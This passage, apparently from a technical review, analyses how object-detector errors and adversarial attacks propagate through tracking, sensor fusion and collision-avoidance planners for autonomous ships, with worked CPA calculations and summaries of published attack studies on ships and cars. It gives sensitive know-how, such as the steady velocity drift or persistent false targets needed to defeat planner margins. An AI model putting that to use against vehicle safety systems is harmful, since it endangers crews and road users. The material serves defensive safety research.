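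Jia and colleagues tested hijacking on 20 stored video clips of road traffic, with a tracker that matched boxes by their overlap. Hijacking took two to three frames on average and almost always succeeded when the attack lasted three. Merely hiding the car for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. The tests show a weakness in a widely used kind of tracker, but they do not provide a success rate for ships, which are further away and move more slowly across the image. The results also cast doubt on a safety argument that relies on confirmation rules alone, since the attack needs fewer frames than the tracker needs to start a new track.

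### What happens to the other errors

A wrong label does less damage to the motion estimate, because a basic tracker does not use labels to estimate motion. A tracker that keeps the most frequent label also corrects occasional mistakes. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a majority vote over five frames is wrong about 6% of the time. The vote does not help when a poisoned detector gives a raft the same wrong label in every frame.

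Some trackers also use labels for matching. *Warpath ASV* (Larsen, Smestad and Haavardsholm, 2024) describes a tracker for the Norwegian research vessels Odin and Frigg that can compare class, size and appearance as well as position and motion. These features can help the tracker tell neighbouring boats apart, but a wrong label could break a correct match and leave one boat with two short tracks.

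Late output mainly makes a track lag behind the target. If each box records when the camera took the image, the tracker can allow for the delay. Without that time, a constant delay shifts the target's estimated position but leaves its velocity correct. But if the delay grows from zero to two seconds over ten seconds, the target ship in the example appears to move at 4.8 m/s instead of 6 m/s.

Timing matters more when own ship is turning, because the tracker calculates a target's position from the direction the camera was pointing when it took the image. At a turn rate of 1° per second, a timing error of one second shifts the estimated position of a target 3,394 m away sideways by 59 m. Larsen and colleagues abandoned one camera partly because its interface did not support automatic timestamps.

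| Error from the detector | Brief or random | Lasting or deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Missed target | Damped: the track continues on its predicted course | No track, or deletion of an existing one |
| False target | Damped: too few detections for confirmation | Amplified: a confirmed track with its own velocity |
| Wrong class | Damped if the tracker compares several frames | Passed on, and may split the track |
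| Wrong position or size | Mostly damped, unless it breaks the match | Amplified if the error grows: a false velocity |
| Late output | A small lag | A steady lag, or a false speed while the delay changes |

### Where the sensors come together

On a vessel with several sensors, the effect of a camera error also depends on whether the system combines their data before or after it detects objects. Infrared-visible fusion, one of the methods Liu and colleagues survey, merges the images from two cameras into one before detection. Any alteration to the visible image enters the merged image, and there is no separate infrared detection to compare with the result. A ship may still be detectable if it stands out strongly in infrared.

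Feature fusion happens one step later. Neural networks extract patterns, such as edges and shapes, from each sensor's data and combine them before producing boxes. Each sensor's influence depends on training, so it is hard to predict whether good radar features will override corrupted camera features. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, warn that sensor fusion can amplify adversarial effects. They present this as a general risk, not a measured result, but the mechanics of tracking suggest two ways it could happen.

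Both arise when each sensor has its own detector and a central tracker combines the detections. Larsen and colleagues use this design for radar and lidar. The tracker gives more weight to detections with a smaller stated uncertainty. Suppose the radar reports a ship's position with an uncertainty of 10 m and the camera with 20 m. If the tracker combines one detection from each, the camera gets 20% of the weight, so a camera error of 25 m moves the combined position by 5 m. If the camera wrongly reports an uncertainty of 5 m, its weight rises to 80% and the same error moves the position by 20 m.

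Frequent detections can give a camera too much weight, just as false precision does. A camera that delivers 12 frames a second contributes 30 detections for each radar scan in a 2.5-second cycle. If the filter treats these detections as independent, the camera's share of the new information rises to about 88%, even when each detection has the correct uncertainty of 20 m. An error repeated in all 30 images then outweighs the more accurate radar measurement.

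A harbour test in Cyprus measured the effect of averaging, although without an attack. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) compared estimates of an inflatable boat's position from a camera and a lidar on shore with the boat's own satellite positions. Within 325 m of the centre of the test area, the root-mean-square error was 4.67 m with lidar alone and 19.50 m with the camera alone. With both, it was 16.43 m, more than three times the error with lidar alone.

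Relying on lidar alone also caused problems. Between 325 and 650 m, the lidar-only tracker lost the boat about 79% of the time, compared with 28% for the camera-only tracker. Further out, the lidar provided no usable track, while the camera-only tracker lost the boat about 31% of the time. A version that chose one sensor at each step kept the error at 5.64 m at close range and switched to the camera further out. The test covered one boat on one recorded route, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how the trackers would perform in other harbours.

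The second way fusion can make things worse is through missed detections. Some trackers give each track a weight that reflects how likely the target is to exist. Each miss multiplies the weight by 1 − P_D, where P_D is the assumed probability of detecting the target. Larsen and Mathiassen combined a radar that reached 1,612 m and scanned 0.8 times a second with a lidar that scanned ten times a second but was reliable only up to 50 m. One of their trackers assumed P_D = 0.4 for both sensors at every distance. The lidar therefore missed a ship 500 m away about 12 times between radar scans, which cut the track's weight to 0.6¹², or about 0.2%, of its earlier value.

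Larsen and Mathiassen scored the trackers with HOTA, which combines how well a tracker finds objects with how consistently it follows each one, up to a maximum of 100%. On a recording with three moving vessels, the combined tracker scored 10.1%, against 85.6% for the same method with radar alone. The lidar was working correctly, but when it did not detect distant ships, the tracker treated this as evidence that they were not there. When Larsen and Mathiassen made the detection probability, P_D, depend on each sensor's coverage, the combined tracker's score rose to 89.5%.

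That correction would not solve the problem when a camera is under attack, because a ship hidden from the detector may be well within the camera's normal range, where the tracker assumes a high P_D. At P_D = 0.9, each miss reduces the weight to a tenth of its previous value, so a few altered images between radar scans could remove a track that the radar still supports. This follows from the equations, but Larsen and Mathiassen did not test cameras or attacks.

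*Maritime object tracking from a commercial vessel* (2025) describes a tracker that could limit this effect. It ran on data from two radars and 12 cameras aboard a ship on the Norwegian coast. The tracker estimated separately whether each type of sensor could detect a given object, so it could keep a track when the object was invisible to one type. The results looked good, but there were no independent position measurements to check them against.

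The last option is to give each sensor its own tracker and combine the finished tracks. A camera error then stays in the camera's track until that final step, where the system can compare that track with an intact radar track. Averaging the tracks lets part of the error into the combined result, but a rule that rejects large disagreements can keep it out.

Larsen and colleagues recommend keeping AIS in a separate track. They found that the timing of AIS positions was often uncertain by as much as 30 seconds, and the target ship in the example covers 180 m in that time. Treating such reports like any other detection could make tracking worse than using the vessel's own sensors alone. A separate track preserves the ship's identity and type without letting a poor or false position shift the main track.

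### Craft that only the camera detects

If only the camera detects an object, the camera's errors pass into the track without measurements from other sensors to reduce them. A kayak without AIS is a typical case, because its weak radar echo can disappear among those from waves. *Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking* (2022) notes that radar's difficulty with small targets has contributed to several accidents involving small boats. Radar can help separate a boat from waves by measuring how fast each moves towards or away from it, but not when those speeds are similar.

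Making the radar more sensitive also produces more false targets. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025) compared detection thresholds on a coastal radar. The high threshold caused the most missed targets, and the low one caused the most false targets. The study's hybrid system looks for weak targets by accumulating radar signals over several scans before deciding whether something is there. It began tracking one weak target earlier than the low-threshold tracker did and produced fewer false targets overall.

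Lidar can detect a kayak, but only at short range. Larsen and colleagues report that its probability of detection falls drastically beyond 50 m, and they consider at least 200 m desirable to leave enough time to react. In the example camera image, a 5 m kayak seen from the side is about 20 pixels wide at 460 m, a distance own ship covers in 77 seconds at 6 m/s. If an attack hides the kayak from the camera detector and the lidar first detects it at 50 m, own ship will reach it in about eight seconds at the same speed.

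Even with a good sensor, an autonomous vessel may be slow to start tracking a craft near a quay. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) considers a kayak that leaves a dock near an autonomous ferry. The tracking system uses a map to separate moving craft from the shore. If the map is imprecise, the kayak is hard to distinguish from the dock, and the system starts tracking it later.

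Camera errors can also affect boats that the radar does detect. *Sensor Combinations in Heterogeneous Multi-sensor Fusion for Maritime Target Tracking* (2019) found that passive sensors, such as cameras, can help separate targets whose radar echoes have merged. If the camera misses one of two boats side by side, the tracker may have only the merged echo and follow both boats as a single track.

Little data exists on how often trackers lose the smallest craft. *USVTrack* (2025), a collection of radar and camera recordings from inland waterways, includes kayaks but does not label them because there were too few. Its labels therefore cannot be used to calculate a miss rate for kayaks.

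Designers still have to decide what to do with a track that only the camera supports. If they also require a radar detection, the system rejects many false targets from a compromised camera, but it also rejects real kayaks with weak radar echoes. If they accept the camera alone, the system keeps tracking the kayaks, but it also tracks any false boat that an attacker can keep in the images long enough for the tracker to confirm it.

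## How wrong tracks change the collision-avoidance decision

The collision-avoidance module uses the tracks from the tracking software to calculate how close each target will come and how soon, then compares both results with fixed limits. An error in a track usually changes what own ship does only if it moves one of these results across a limit. Own ship may then hold its course towards a collision or turn unnecessarily.

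### Calculating the closest approach

Let p be the target's position relative to own ship, and v its velocity relative to own ship. If neither ship turns or changes speed, the target will be at p + vt after t seconds. The square of the distance between them is then:

|p + vt|² = |p|² + 2t(p·v) + t²|v|²

This reaches its minimum when 2(p·v) + 2t|v|² = 0, which gives the time to the closest point of approach:

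TCPA = −(p·v)/|v|²

Putting this time back into the first equation gives the distance at that point:

DCPA = |p × v|/|v|

In two dimensions, p × v is the eastward part of p times the northward part of v, minus the northward part of p times the eastward part of v. A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point.

In the example encounter, p = (2,400, 2,400) m. Own ship moves north and the target west, both at 6 m/s, so v = (−6, −6) m/s. Then p·v = −28,800 and |v|² = 72, which gives a TCPA of 400 seconds. The cross product of p and v is zero, so the DCPA is also zero.

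Now suppose a slowly growing position error makes the target's westward speed look like 5 m/s. The relative velocity becomes (−5, −6) m/s, p·v becomes −26,400 and |v|² becomes 61. The TCPA rises to 433 seconds and the DCPA to 2,400/√61 ≈ 307 m. On this track, own ship appears to cross safely ahead of the target.

Whether a wrong track changes the decision depends on the collision-avoidance module's safety margin. The table compares a module that acts when the DCPA is below 300 m with one that acts when it is below 1 nautical mile (1,852 m).

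| Westward speed in the track | DCPA | TCPA | 300 m margin | 1 nautical mile margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s (true) | 0 m | 400 s | Acts | Acts |
| 5.5 m/s | 147 m | 417 s | Acts | Acts |
| 5 m/s | 307 m | 433 s | Holds course | Acts |
| 3 m/s | 1,073 m | 480 s | Holds course | Acts |
| 1 m/s | 1,973 m | 454 s | Holds course | Holds course |

An error of 1 m/s is just enough to defeat the smaller margin. Defeating the larger one would take an error of more than 4.7 m/s, with the track showing a westward speed below about 1.3 m/s. But a vessel with the larger margin would be constantly avoiding other vessels in a harbour, where most traffic passes within a nautical mile.

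Real planners differ by about as much as the two in the table. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner that penalises a route only if it comes within 125 to 250 m of a target, depending on the direction, so a predicted pass at 307 m would add no penalty. That planner is for an 8.45 m boat and plans less than a minute ahead, so it needs less room than a merchant ship does. *Collision-avoidance capabilities reduction after a cyber-attack to the navigation sensors* (Longo, Martelli and colleagues) describes a University of Genoa planner that tries to keep about 1 nautical mile from every target.

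Velocity errors distort the predicted closest approach more than position errors do, because the module projects them forward until that point. About 0.71 m/s of the 1 m/s error points across the two ships' relative path, which adds up to just over 300 m in 433 seconds. If the track had the right velocity but a position 60 m too far east, the DCPA would be 42 m, and both modules would act.

The error also has to last. If the track's velocity is wrong by 1 m/s but its position stays correct, the calculated DCPA shrinks as the ships get closer. It falls below 300 m after about ten seconds, when the module with the smaller margin acts with almost all of its time left. To hold the DCPA at 307 m, the false position has to keep drifting from the real one at 1 m/s. An attacker who controls the camera images could produce this drift, but random noise almost never would.

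If a missed target's track appears late, the same turn leaves less clearance. The 45° turn to starboard clears the target by about 1,300 m if made at the start of the encounter, but by only about 325 m if made 100 seconds before the vessels would collide. These distances don't allow for the time the ship needs to turn.

### When the wrong rule applies

The track also determines which of the COLREGs the software applies. Liu and colleagues describe turning these rules into algorithms as a continuing challenge. Seafarers wrote the rules for other seafarers and included few numbers, which makes them hard to code. Breaking them is dangerous even on crewed ships. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites a fault-tree analysis of 513 reported collisions in which COLREGs violations were the largest contributing factor.

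**A velocity error can make a head-on encounter look like a crossing.** Rule 14 covers ships on "nearly reciprocal" courses, which Eriksen and colleagues note designers often take to mean within 6°. A sideways velocity error of 1 m/s turns the apparent course of a ship moving at 6 m/s by 9.5°, enough to take it outside that range. The effect is larger for slower boats, reaching 22° at 2.5 m/s, the speed of the target boat in their sea trials. In those trials, the course estimates from radar often fluctuated by more than 20°, and in one run by up to 40°.

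The harm depends on the direction of the error. If the track shows a head-on ship as crossing from starboard, own ship gives way by turning to starboard, which is also what Rule 14 requires. If the track shows the ship as crossing from port, own ship acts as the stand-on vessel and holds its course. The other crew should still turn to starboard, and that may be enough to avoid a collision. But if both ships run the same software and make the same error, neither turns.

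A vessel overtaking another must give way. If a small heading error makes the overtaking look like a crossing in which own ship stands on, the software holds its course. The other crew also holds course, correctly, because they see a vessel overtaking them.

The danger of a misread role depends on what the software does as the stand-on vessel. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), a rule-following ship model applies no control input in that role. The model collided in about 3 to 4% of 2,000 simulated encounters, each time because the other vessel did not follow the traffic rules. Those tests involved no misread roles, but a misread role could create a similar situation, because software that wrongly classifies its own vessel as stand-on would treat a crew correctly holding course as one ignoring the rules.

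Other planners try to avoid a collision regardless of the role the rules assign them. In one of the trials by Eriksen and colleagues, the target approached from port and deliberately did not give way. The planner steered its boat to starboard, and the boats came no closer than 231.7 m. With this kind of planner, a reversed role is more likely to cause a late or awkward manoeuvre than a collision, as long as the track's position and velocity are roughly right.

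**Fishing or sailing vessel read as power-driven.** As with the mislabelled sailing boat, software that mistakes a trawler with its nets out for an ordinary power-driven vessel may hold its course when it should give way. The trawler may also be unable to turn quickly. If the software instead mistakes an ordinary power-driven vessel for a fishing or sailing vessel, own ship gives way to a vessel that is also giving way, and the two can turn into each other's path.

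Many planners are unaffected by this error because they don't use the vessel's type to decide who gives way. Eriksen and colleagues built theirs around Rules 8 and 13 to 17, and the planner in Kuwata, Wolf and colleagues' *Safe Maritime Navigation with COLREGS Using Velocity Obstacles* handles only crossing, overtaking and head-on encounters. Both would treat even a correctly labelled trawler as an ordinary motor vessel. Once developers add Rule 18, which assigns give-way duties by vessel type, attackers can change the ship's course by causing it to misclassify another vessel.

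### How different planners respond

Four families of planner are common in research on autonomous vessels. They differ in how they handle a real ship that has no track, a false track where there is no ship, and a track that flickers (disappears and reappears, or jumps between values).

| Planner family | Missed target | False target | Flickering target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity obstacles | Rules out no velocities | Rules out safe velocities | Can change the command every cycle |
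| Sampling-based planning | Route may run into the ship | Route bends around empty water | Matters when the planner recalculates |
| Model predictive control | Adds no collision cost | Adds a cost that can pull the ship off course | Smaller effect if changing plans has a cost |
| Learned policy | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training |

**Velocity obstacles.** A velocity obstacle is the set of own-ship velocities that would lead to a collision if both ships then kept going straight. On a graph of possible velocities, each target produces a cone, and the planner picks the best velocity outside all the cones. In the example encounter, with a margin of 300 m, the cone extends 5.1° to either side of the line to the target, and own ship's true velocity relative to the target lies along the cone's center line. If the track shows the target moving at 5 m/s instead of 6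 m/s, the calculated relative velocity points 5.2° to one side, just outside the cone, and the planner treats the collision course as safe. The same error makes the DCPA test fail, because the two tests are equivalent.

Kuwata and colleagues, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, added the COLREGs by ruling out further velocities. When a target crosses from starboard, for example, the planner rejects velocities that would take own ship across the target's bow. It applies this rule only if the DCPA and TCPA are both within set limits, and it recalculates once a second. They warn that uncertainty about the situation can switch these restrictions on and off very frequently, so that own ship "chatters" between commands. They therefore keep a rule in force for a set number of cycles after the target last met its conditions.

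That memory is a partial remedy because the planner stores it under the target's track number. If the tracker deletes a track and later gives the same ship a new number, the memory does not carry over.

*COLREG-RRT* criticizes velocity obstacles and similar reactive methods because vessels have a lot of inertia and often cannot reach the chosen course in time. Kuwata and colleagues report that the planner takes about one millisecond per cycle, but this speed does little to make up for a late track if the ship needs a minute to turn.

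**Sampling-based planning.** The Genoa planner, described in *COLREG-Compliant Optimal Path Planning for Real-Time Guidance and Control of Autonomous Ships* (2021), builds a tree of possible routes by adding random points and connecting them with straight segments. It predicts each target's position by assuming constant velocity and rejects any segment that comes closer to a target than the safety distance. It then looks for a remaining route with small turns, a short path, good clearance or some mix of these, depending on how the designers weight them.

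The safety distance is a hard limit, so a false target rules out every route that passes too close to it, even if the alternatives are inconvenient, while a missed target rules out no routes. The effect of a flickering track depends on timing, because the planner reads the tracks only when it recalculates the route, at a fixed rate. A flicker that falls entirely between two calculations has no effect. But if the planner recalculates every 30 seconds, for example, and a track vanishes just before a calculation, own ship will spend the next 30 seconds (180 m at 6 m/s) on a route planned without that target, even if the track returns after one second.

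The Genoa study recommends accounting for the detection system's uncertainty when setting the safety distance. This helps against ordinary errors, but not necessarily against an attack.

Eriksen and colleagues' planner uses model predictive control. It scores sequences of up to three manoeuvres and recalculates every five seconds. An earlier planner from the same research group, which used the dynamic window method, repeatedly changed its planned manoeuvre when the radar tracks were noisy. The new planner adds a fixed penalty for departing from the previous plan, so that small changes in a track no longer justify a new manoeuvre.

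Tests of the planner in the Trondheimsfjord in Norway in October 2017 used a 12 m converted lifeboat as the target. In the six runs that used radar tracks, the planner generally manoeuvred the vessel smoothly despite large errors in the lifeboat's estimated course, and the closest distances to the lifeboat ranged from 100.8 to 231.7 m. This is good evidence that a planner can tolerate noise that scatters around the true value, but none of the runs included a steady false drift.

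A penalty for changing plans could in principle make the planner slow to react to a real danger. The values that Eriksen and colleagues chose make this unlikely for a ship straight ahead, because changing the plan adds 4,200 penalty points, while each predicted second inside the innermost zone around a target adds at least 6,000. In a follow-up trial in 2018, Eriksen and Breivik found that own ship was slow to return to its route after passing a target because the penalty for changing course was a little too high. They did not consider this a safety problem.

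In one of the 2017 runs at sea, a false target changed the autonomous boat's course. As the boat overtook the lifeboat, its radar tracker picked up a navigational aid ahead and to port. The tracker could not tell fixed objects from moving ones, so the planner treated the aid as another vessel and turned the boat back towards its route early, about 200 m in front of the lifeboat. No attack was involved, and the distance was adequate for boats of that size.

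The trials also suggest that broken rules are an unreliable sign of bad tracks. In a head-on run with accurate AIS data, the planner turned to port, contrary to Rule 14, and passed at 197.8 m. In the two head-on runs with noisy radar tracks, it turned to starboard, as the rule requires.

A learned policy is a neural network trained in simulation to turn tracks directly into thrust and steering commands. It has no explicit margin that engineers could compare with the DCPA, so they have to test how it responds to a wrong track.

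Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, tested collision avoidance with degraded tracking data on simulated 2 m boats in a square arena 32 m across, with three to six other boats. For three seconds in each scenario, the tracker received measurements that were two seconds old and had ten times the usual noise, but it still assumed normal noise. Five kinds of learned policy reached their goal without a collision or timeout in 76 to 91% of runs. A model predictive controller did so in 34% and collided in 61%.

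The large gap does not show that learned policies cope better with bad tracks in general. Every run in that comparison included the disturbance, so the figures do not separate the effect of wrong tracks from the difficulty of avoiding several boats in a very small space. The result for one model predictive controller also does not represent all such controllers, given how well another did in the Trondheimsfjord. The disturbance consisted of noise and delay, with no missed or false targets.

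Learned policies can also differ a good deal between training runs of the same method. One of the five methods had an average success rate of 86%, but the standard deviation across five training runs was almost 13 percentage points. A developer who retrains a policy therefore has to test it again.

### When a false target uses up the room

A false target can be dangerous even if own ship avoids it perfectly, because the real ships still need room. Longo and colleagues list what the Genoa planner does when room runs short:

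1. It looks for a manoeuvre that follows the COLREGs, keeps about 1 nautical mile from every target and does not lengthen the route too much.
2. If there is none, it looks for a manoeuvre that breaks the COLREGs but keeps the distance.
3. If that fails too, it reduces the safety distance step by step until it finds a possible manoeuvre.

This order of steps is reasonable when the tracks are right. The planner relaxes the rules before it relaxes the distance requirement, and it always tries to find some way to avoid a collision. It does not slow down, because ships at sea normally avoid each other by steering. In the example encounter, a single turn of about 66° to starboard takes own ship behind the target with a nautical mile to spare, so the planner can stop at the first step.

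Suppose the tracks also contain a false stationary ship 2,000 m due east. To stay a nautical mile away from it, own ship must avoid every course between about 22° and 158°. This rules out the 66° turn to starboard, and a turn of 158° would send own ship almost back the way it came. If the planner rejects that detour, it has no lawful manoeuvre left and moves to the second step, where it can choose a 66° turn to port. This turn keeps the full distance from both targets but takes own ship across the bow of the real one, whose crew expect a turn to starboard.

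If shallow water or another false target blocks the port side, the planner moves to the third step and reduces the safety distance. The best remaining course, about 47°, runs between the two targets and passes each at about 1,360 m. The planner has then reduced the vessel's distance from a real ship by more than a quarter to avoid a false target.

In open water, 1,360 m is still a comfortable distance, but in a narrow channel the same logic starts with much less room. The Genoa planner's designers intended it for open water. The example also assumes that the real track is accurate. If the track contains the 1 m/s error from earlier, the real clearance may be smaller than the planner calculates. A false target can also make a missed one more dangerous by blocking the way around it. Longo and colleagues later attacked this planner with false targets in simulation.

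### Turning too early in bad weather

Natural noise mostly has the opposite effect, making a vessel avoid other ships too soon. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 175 m container ship off the Port of Los Angeles. It met one ship crossing its path and another head-on, and all three ships were moving at 10 m/s. Heavy rain and fog weakened the simulated radar echoes, which made the measured positions and velocities less accurate.

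In ideal weather, the targets' positions were uncertain by about 0.1 m and their velocities by 0.02 m/s. In severe weather, with 100 mm of rain an hour, the uncertainty rose to about ±60 m in position and ±15 m/s in velocity, which is more than the ships' own speed. The uncertainty fell again as the ships got closer.

The module that triggers collision avoidance calculated the DCPA and TCPA from each new measurement. In severe weather, it switched on at 20.15, 21.55, 22.35 and 29.75 seconds, while the ships were still outside the zone in which it should have acted. Own ship therefore turned earlier and further, deviating from its heading by up to 55°, compared with 31.5° in ideal weather.

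| Weather | Closest distance to crossing ship | Closest distance to head-on ship |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 606 m | 701 m |
| Moderate | 607 m | 784 m |
| Severe | 610 m | 1,137 m |

The extra distance in bad weather came from unnecessary turns, so Patil and colleagues do not interpret it as improved safety. They warn that such turns could be hazardous in heavy traffic, where avoiding one ship too early can create an encounter with another. A second set of runs used different radars in the same severe weather. With a more powerful radar, own ship passed the head-on ship at 771 m, close to the distance in ideal weather. With a weaker one, false triggers became more frequent and the planned route more erratic. Own ship kept a safe distance in every run.

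The early turns happen because the module checks the tracks repeatedly and acts as soon as one result crosses the limit. With enough random noise, one soon will, even if most do not. An attacker who wants a collision needs an error that keeps every result on the safe side of the limit. The simulation is therefore evidence that noisy tracks change a ship's course, but its reassuring distances cannot be assumed to hold for deliberate errors.

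These results may not carry over fully to real rain either. Patil and colleagues calculate the error in measured distance as c/(2B√(2·SNR)), where c is the speed of light, B is the radar's bandwidth and SNR is the ratio of echo power to noise power. At their standard bandwidth of 20 MHz, a standard deviation of 60 m corresponds to an echo with less than 1% of the noise power. A real radar would probably lose such a ship for many scans at a time. As Patil and colleagues describe it, the simulated radar still measures every ship that is in range and not blocked from view. The runs therefore include many wrong positions but none of the missed detections that would accompany them.

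## Experiments on whether perception attacks change what a vehicle does

Bad weather changed a ship's course in the Los Angeles simulation, but the simulation did not include a deliberate attack. To find out what an attacker could achieve, researchers have to corrupt the input on purpose, let the software steer and record where the vehicle goes. The most direct evidence for ships comes from the University of Genoa, where researchers fed false ships to a collision-avoidance planner. The experiments that begin with an attack on a camera's object detector involve cars.

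### False ships in the Genoa simulations

Longo and colleagues simulated an autonomous ship on a 15-nautical-mile route in open water. The attacker tried to draw it to a chosen point off that route, such as a minefield or a place where pirates could seize it, by adding a fictitious ship that seemed to approach head-on. Rule 14 requires a turn to starboard in that situation. Over 96,780 runs in the 2022 study, the autonomous ship passed on average 470 m from the chosen point, with a standard deviation of 371 m.

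The attack's accuracy depended heavily on where the attacker's chosen point was. Longo and colleagues divided the sea around the route into about 170 areas of 300 by 1,000 m. Own ship came within 100 m of the chosen point in 23 of them, but missed it by more than a kilometre in some others. The attack worked best for points close to the path of a genuine avoidance manoeuvre, because the attacker could only exploit the planner's normal behaviour, which was to obey the traffic rules and keep detours short.

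The average of 470 m is hard to judge because Longo and colleagues do not report what happened with false ships in random positions. The planner's normal detours took the ship up to about 3,000 m to one side, and all the chosen points lay within that range. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from choosing points that the ship was likely to pass anyway.

A follow-up by Longo, Martelli and colleagues (2023), *Adversarial waypoint injection attacks on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, covers head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters and reports a mean distance of 133 m, a large improvement for the attacker. The abstract gives no spread and no separate figures for the three kinds of encounter, so the attack could work badly in one of them.

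Both results measure how close the ship came to a fixed point, not how often it collided. That is a reasonable measure for a minefield or a shoal. To hit another vessel, the ship would have to reach that point at the same time as the other vessel. The planner would steer away from any vessel it was tracking, so an attacker would also have to hide the other vessel from the planner.

The 2022 study assumes that the attacker is already on the ship's navigation network and can send false AIS messages over it. The planner's only information about other ships came from AIS. The experiment used no camera, radar or object detector, so it starts after detection and tracking have already failed. A vessel's radar would show no echo at the false ship's position, so Longo and colleagues recommend combining AIS with other sensors.

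The planner would respond in the same way to a false track from a camera. But an attacker would have to keep a false ship moving believably in the images until own ship had turned far enough. In the simulation, own ship could turn by at most 0.2° per second, so a 30° turn took 150 seconds.

### Car attacks that fooled only the detector

Researchers have attacked the object detectors used in cars for years, usually by putting a printed pattern on a stop sign or a person's clothes and counting the images in which the detector fails. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether such attacks also change how a car drives.

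Researchers printed full-size stop signs for five combinations of attack and detector, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, and dropped detections of the stop sign to match the measured rates. The attacks hid the sign in 5 to 71% of images, averaged over all distances. The car still stopped in all ten runs for each attack at each speed tested, which were 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

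The attack's effect on the detector was also small. YOLOv2 missed the attacked stop sign 71% of the time, but it could not detect even an ordinary one beyond 20 m. Averaged over the same distances, it missed the ordinary sign about 66% of the time, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

The result of zero applies only to the stop signs. An earlier attack that used a patterned T-shirt to hide a pedestrian caused collisions in about 47% of runs on average. Wang and colleagues are right that a high miss rate doesn't prove a danger to the vehicle, but their results don't show that older attacks were harmless in general.

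The test may also have been too easy. The simulator dropped detections independently at random, whereas real detectors often miss an object several times in a row, and those longer gaps are harder for a tracker to bridge.

### Distance and timing

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances at which detecting the stop sign could still affect whether the car stopped. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to stop. For one attack on YOLOv3, the redesign raised the average share of images in which the detector missed the sign only from 53% to 70%, but between 15 and 20 m from the sign it raised the share from 13% to 94%. The car stopped in all ten runs with the original pattern and ran the sign in all ten with the new one.

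Two other comparisons from the same study support this explanation. Both keep the attack the same and change only the car's braking or speed.

| What changed | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Sign attack redesigned for the critical distance (YOLOv3, 30 mph) | 0% | 100% |
| Gentler braking with the original sign attack (YOLOv5, 35 mph) | 0% | 20% |
| Speed raised from 25 to 35 mph with the original T-shirt attack (mean of three detectors) | 7% | 80% |

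A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop from 35 mph, while one that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 m. The original attack hid the sign in 12% of images between 20 and 25 m, but in all of them between 35 and 40 m. A car that brakes more gently therefore has to detect the sign at a distance where the attack succeeds more often. Higher speed has a similar effect.

A late detection can be as harmful as a missing one. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used projected light to create many false objects, which overloaded the detector's final filtering step and the tracker, whose workload grows with the square of the number of tracks. The attack delayed perception by an average of 2.5 seconds. In car simulators, this led to collisions or missed stop signs at an average rate of 97%, compared with 0% for earlier delay attacks.

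At 35 mph, a car travels 39 m in 2.5 seconds, almost twice the distance it needs to stop under hard braking. In the same physical conditions, the earlier attacks caused about a tenth of that delay, or about 4 m of travel. Any delay reduces the car's safety margin and can exceed it if large enough.

### Persistence and the tracker's memory

The same figures show why the tracker blocked the original stop-sign attacks. Suppose a tracker deletes a track after six misses in a row, one of the settings Wang and colleagues tested. If the detector has an independent 13% chance of missing the sign in each image, the probability that it misses the sign in all six given images is about 1 in 207,000. If the chance per image is 94%, that probability is about 69%.

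The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the sign in 90 to 100% of trials with every tracker setting, even one that kept a track for 40 images without a detection. This is likely because the detector could barely detect the sign from the start, so the tracker did not get the few detections it needs to start a track until the car was too close to stop.

False targets also have to last. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues put patterned shirts on simulated pedestrians to make a car detect a stop sign that wasn't there. The car never came to a full stop in ten runs with one pedestrian, or with two who stood still. It stopped in five out of ten runs when two pedestrians walked beside it and stayed in its view.

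The number of false detections does not explain this difference. The driving program reported a stop sign about 26 times per run with the two standing pedestrians and 22 times with the two walking ones. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the walking pair kept the pattern in view and repeatedly slowed the car, so it was already moving slowly when it reached the junction.

The pattern's own contribution is much less certain. Two walking pedestrians in shirts with an ordinary picture of a flower stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and two in plain shirts stopped it once. If the adversarial pattern were no better than the flower picture, a difference at least as large as five runs to three would occur about 65% of the time (Fisher's exact test). A difference as large as the one between walking and standing would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The study is therefore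 better evidence that persistence matters than that this pattern is strong. It also tested a single driving program, the only one of 27 that handled ordinary stop signs properly.

A small persistent error can also be enough if it keeps growing. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a fixed pattern to vehicles in recorded traffic scenes. As the camera passed and its angle to the pattern changed, the detected position shifted further, by an average of 12, 29 and then 52 cm over three frames. The tracking and prediction software treated this shift as a vehicle moving into the car's path, turning a growing position error into a false velocity, as described earlier for ships.

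In scenes that Ju and colleagues had not used to design the pattern, the planner called for hard braking in 55% of cases with one set of tracking, prediction and planning software and in 62% with another. Their headline rate of 87.5% comes from only eight scenes, which they had used to design the pattern. The recordings also continued unchanged when the planner braked, so the experiment did not show whether the car would have corrected its mistake as its view changed. The pattern's effect also depended strongly on the detector, since a pattern designed for one model moved the position reported by another by at most 13 cm.

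### From cars to ships

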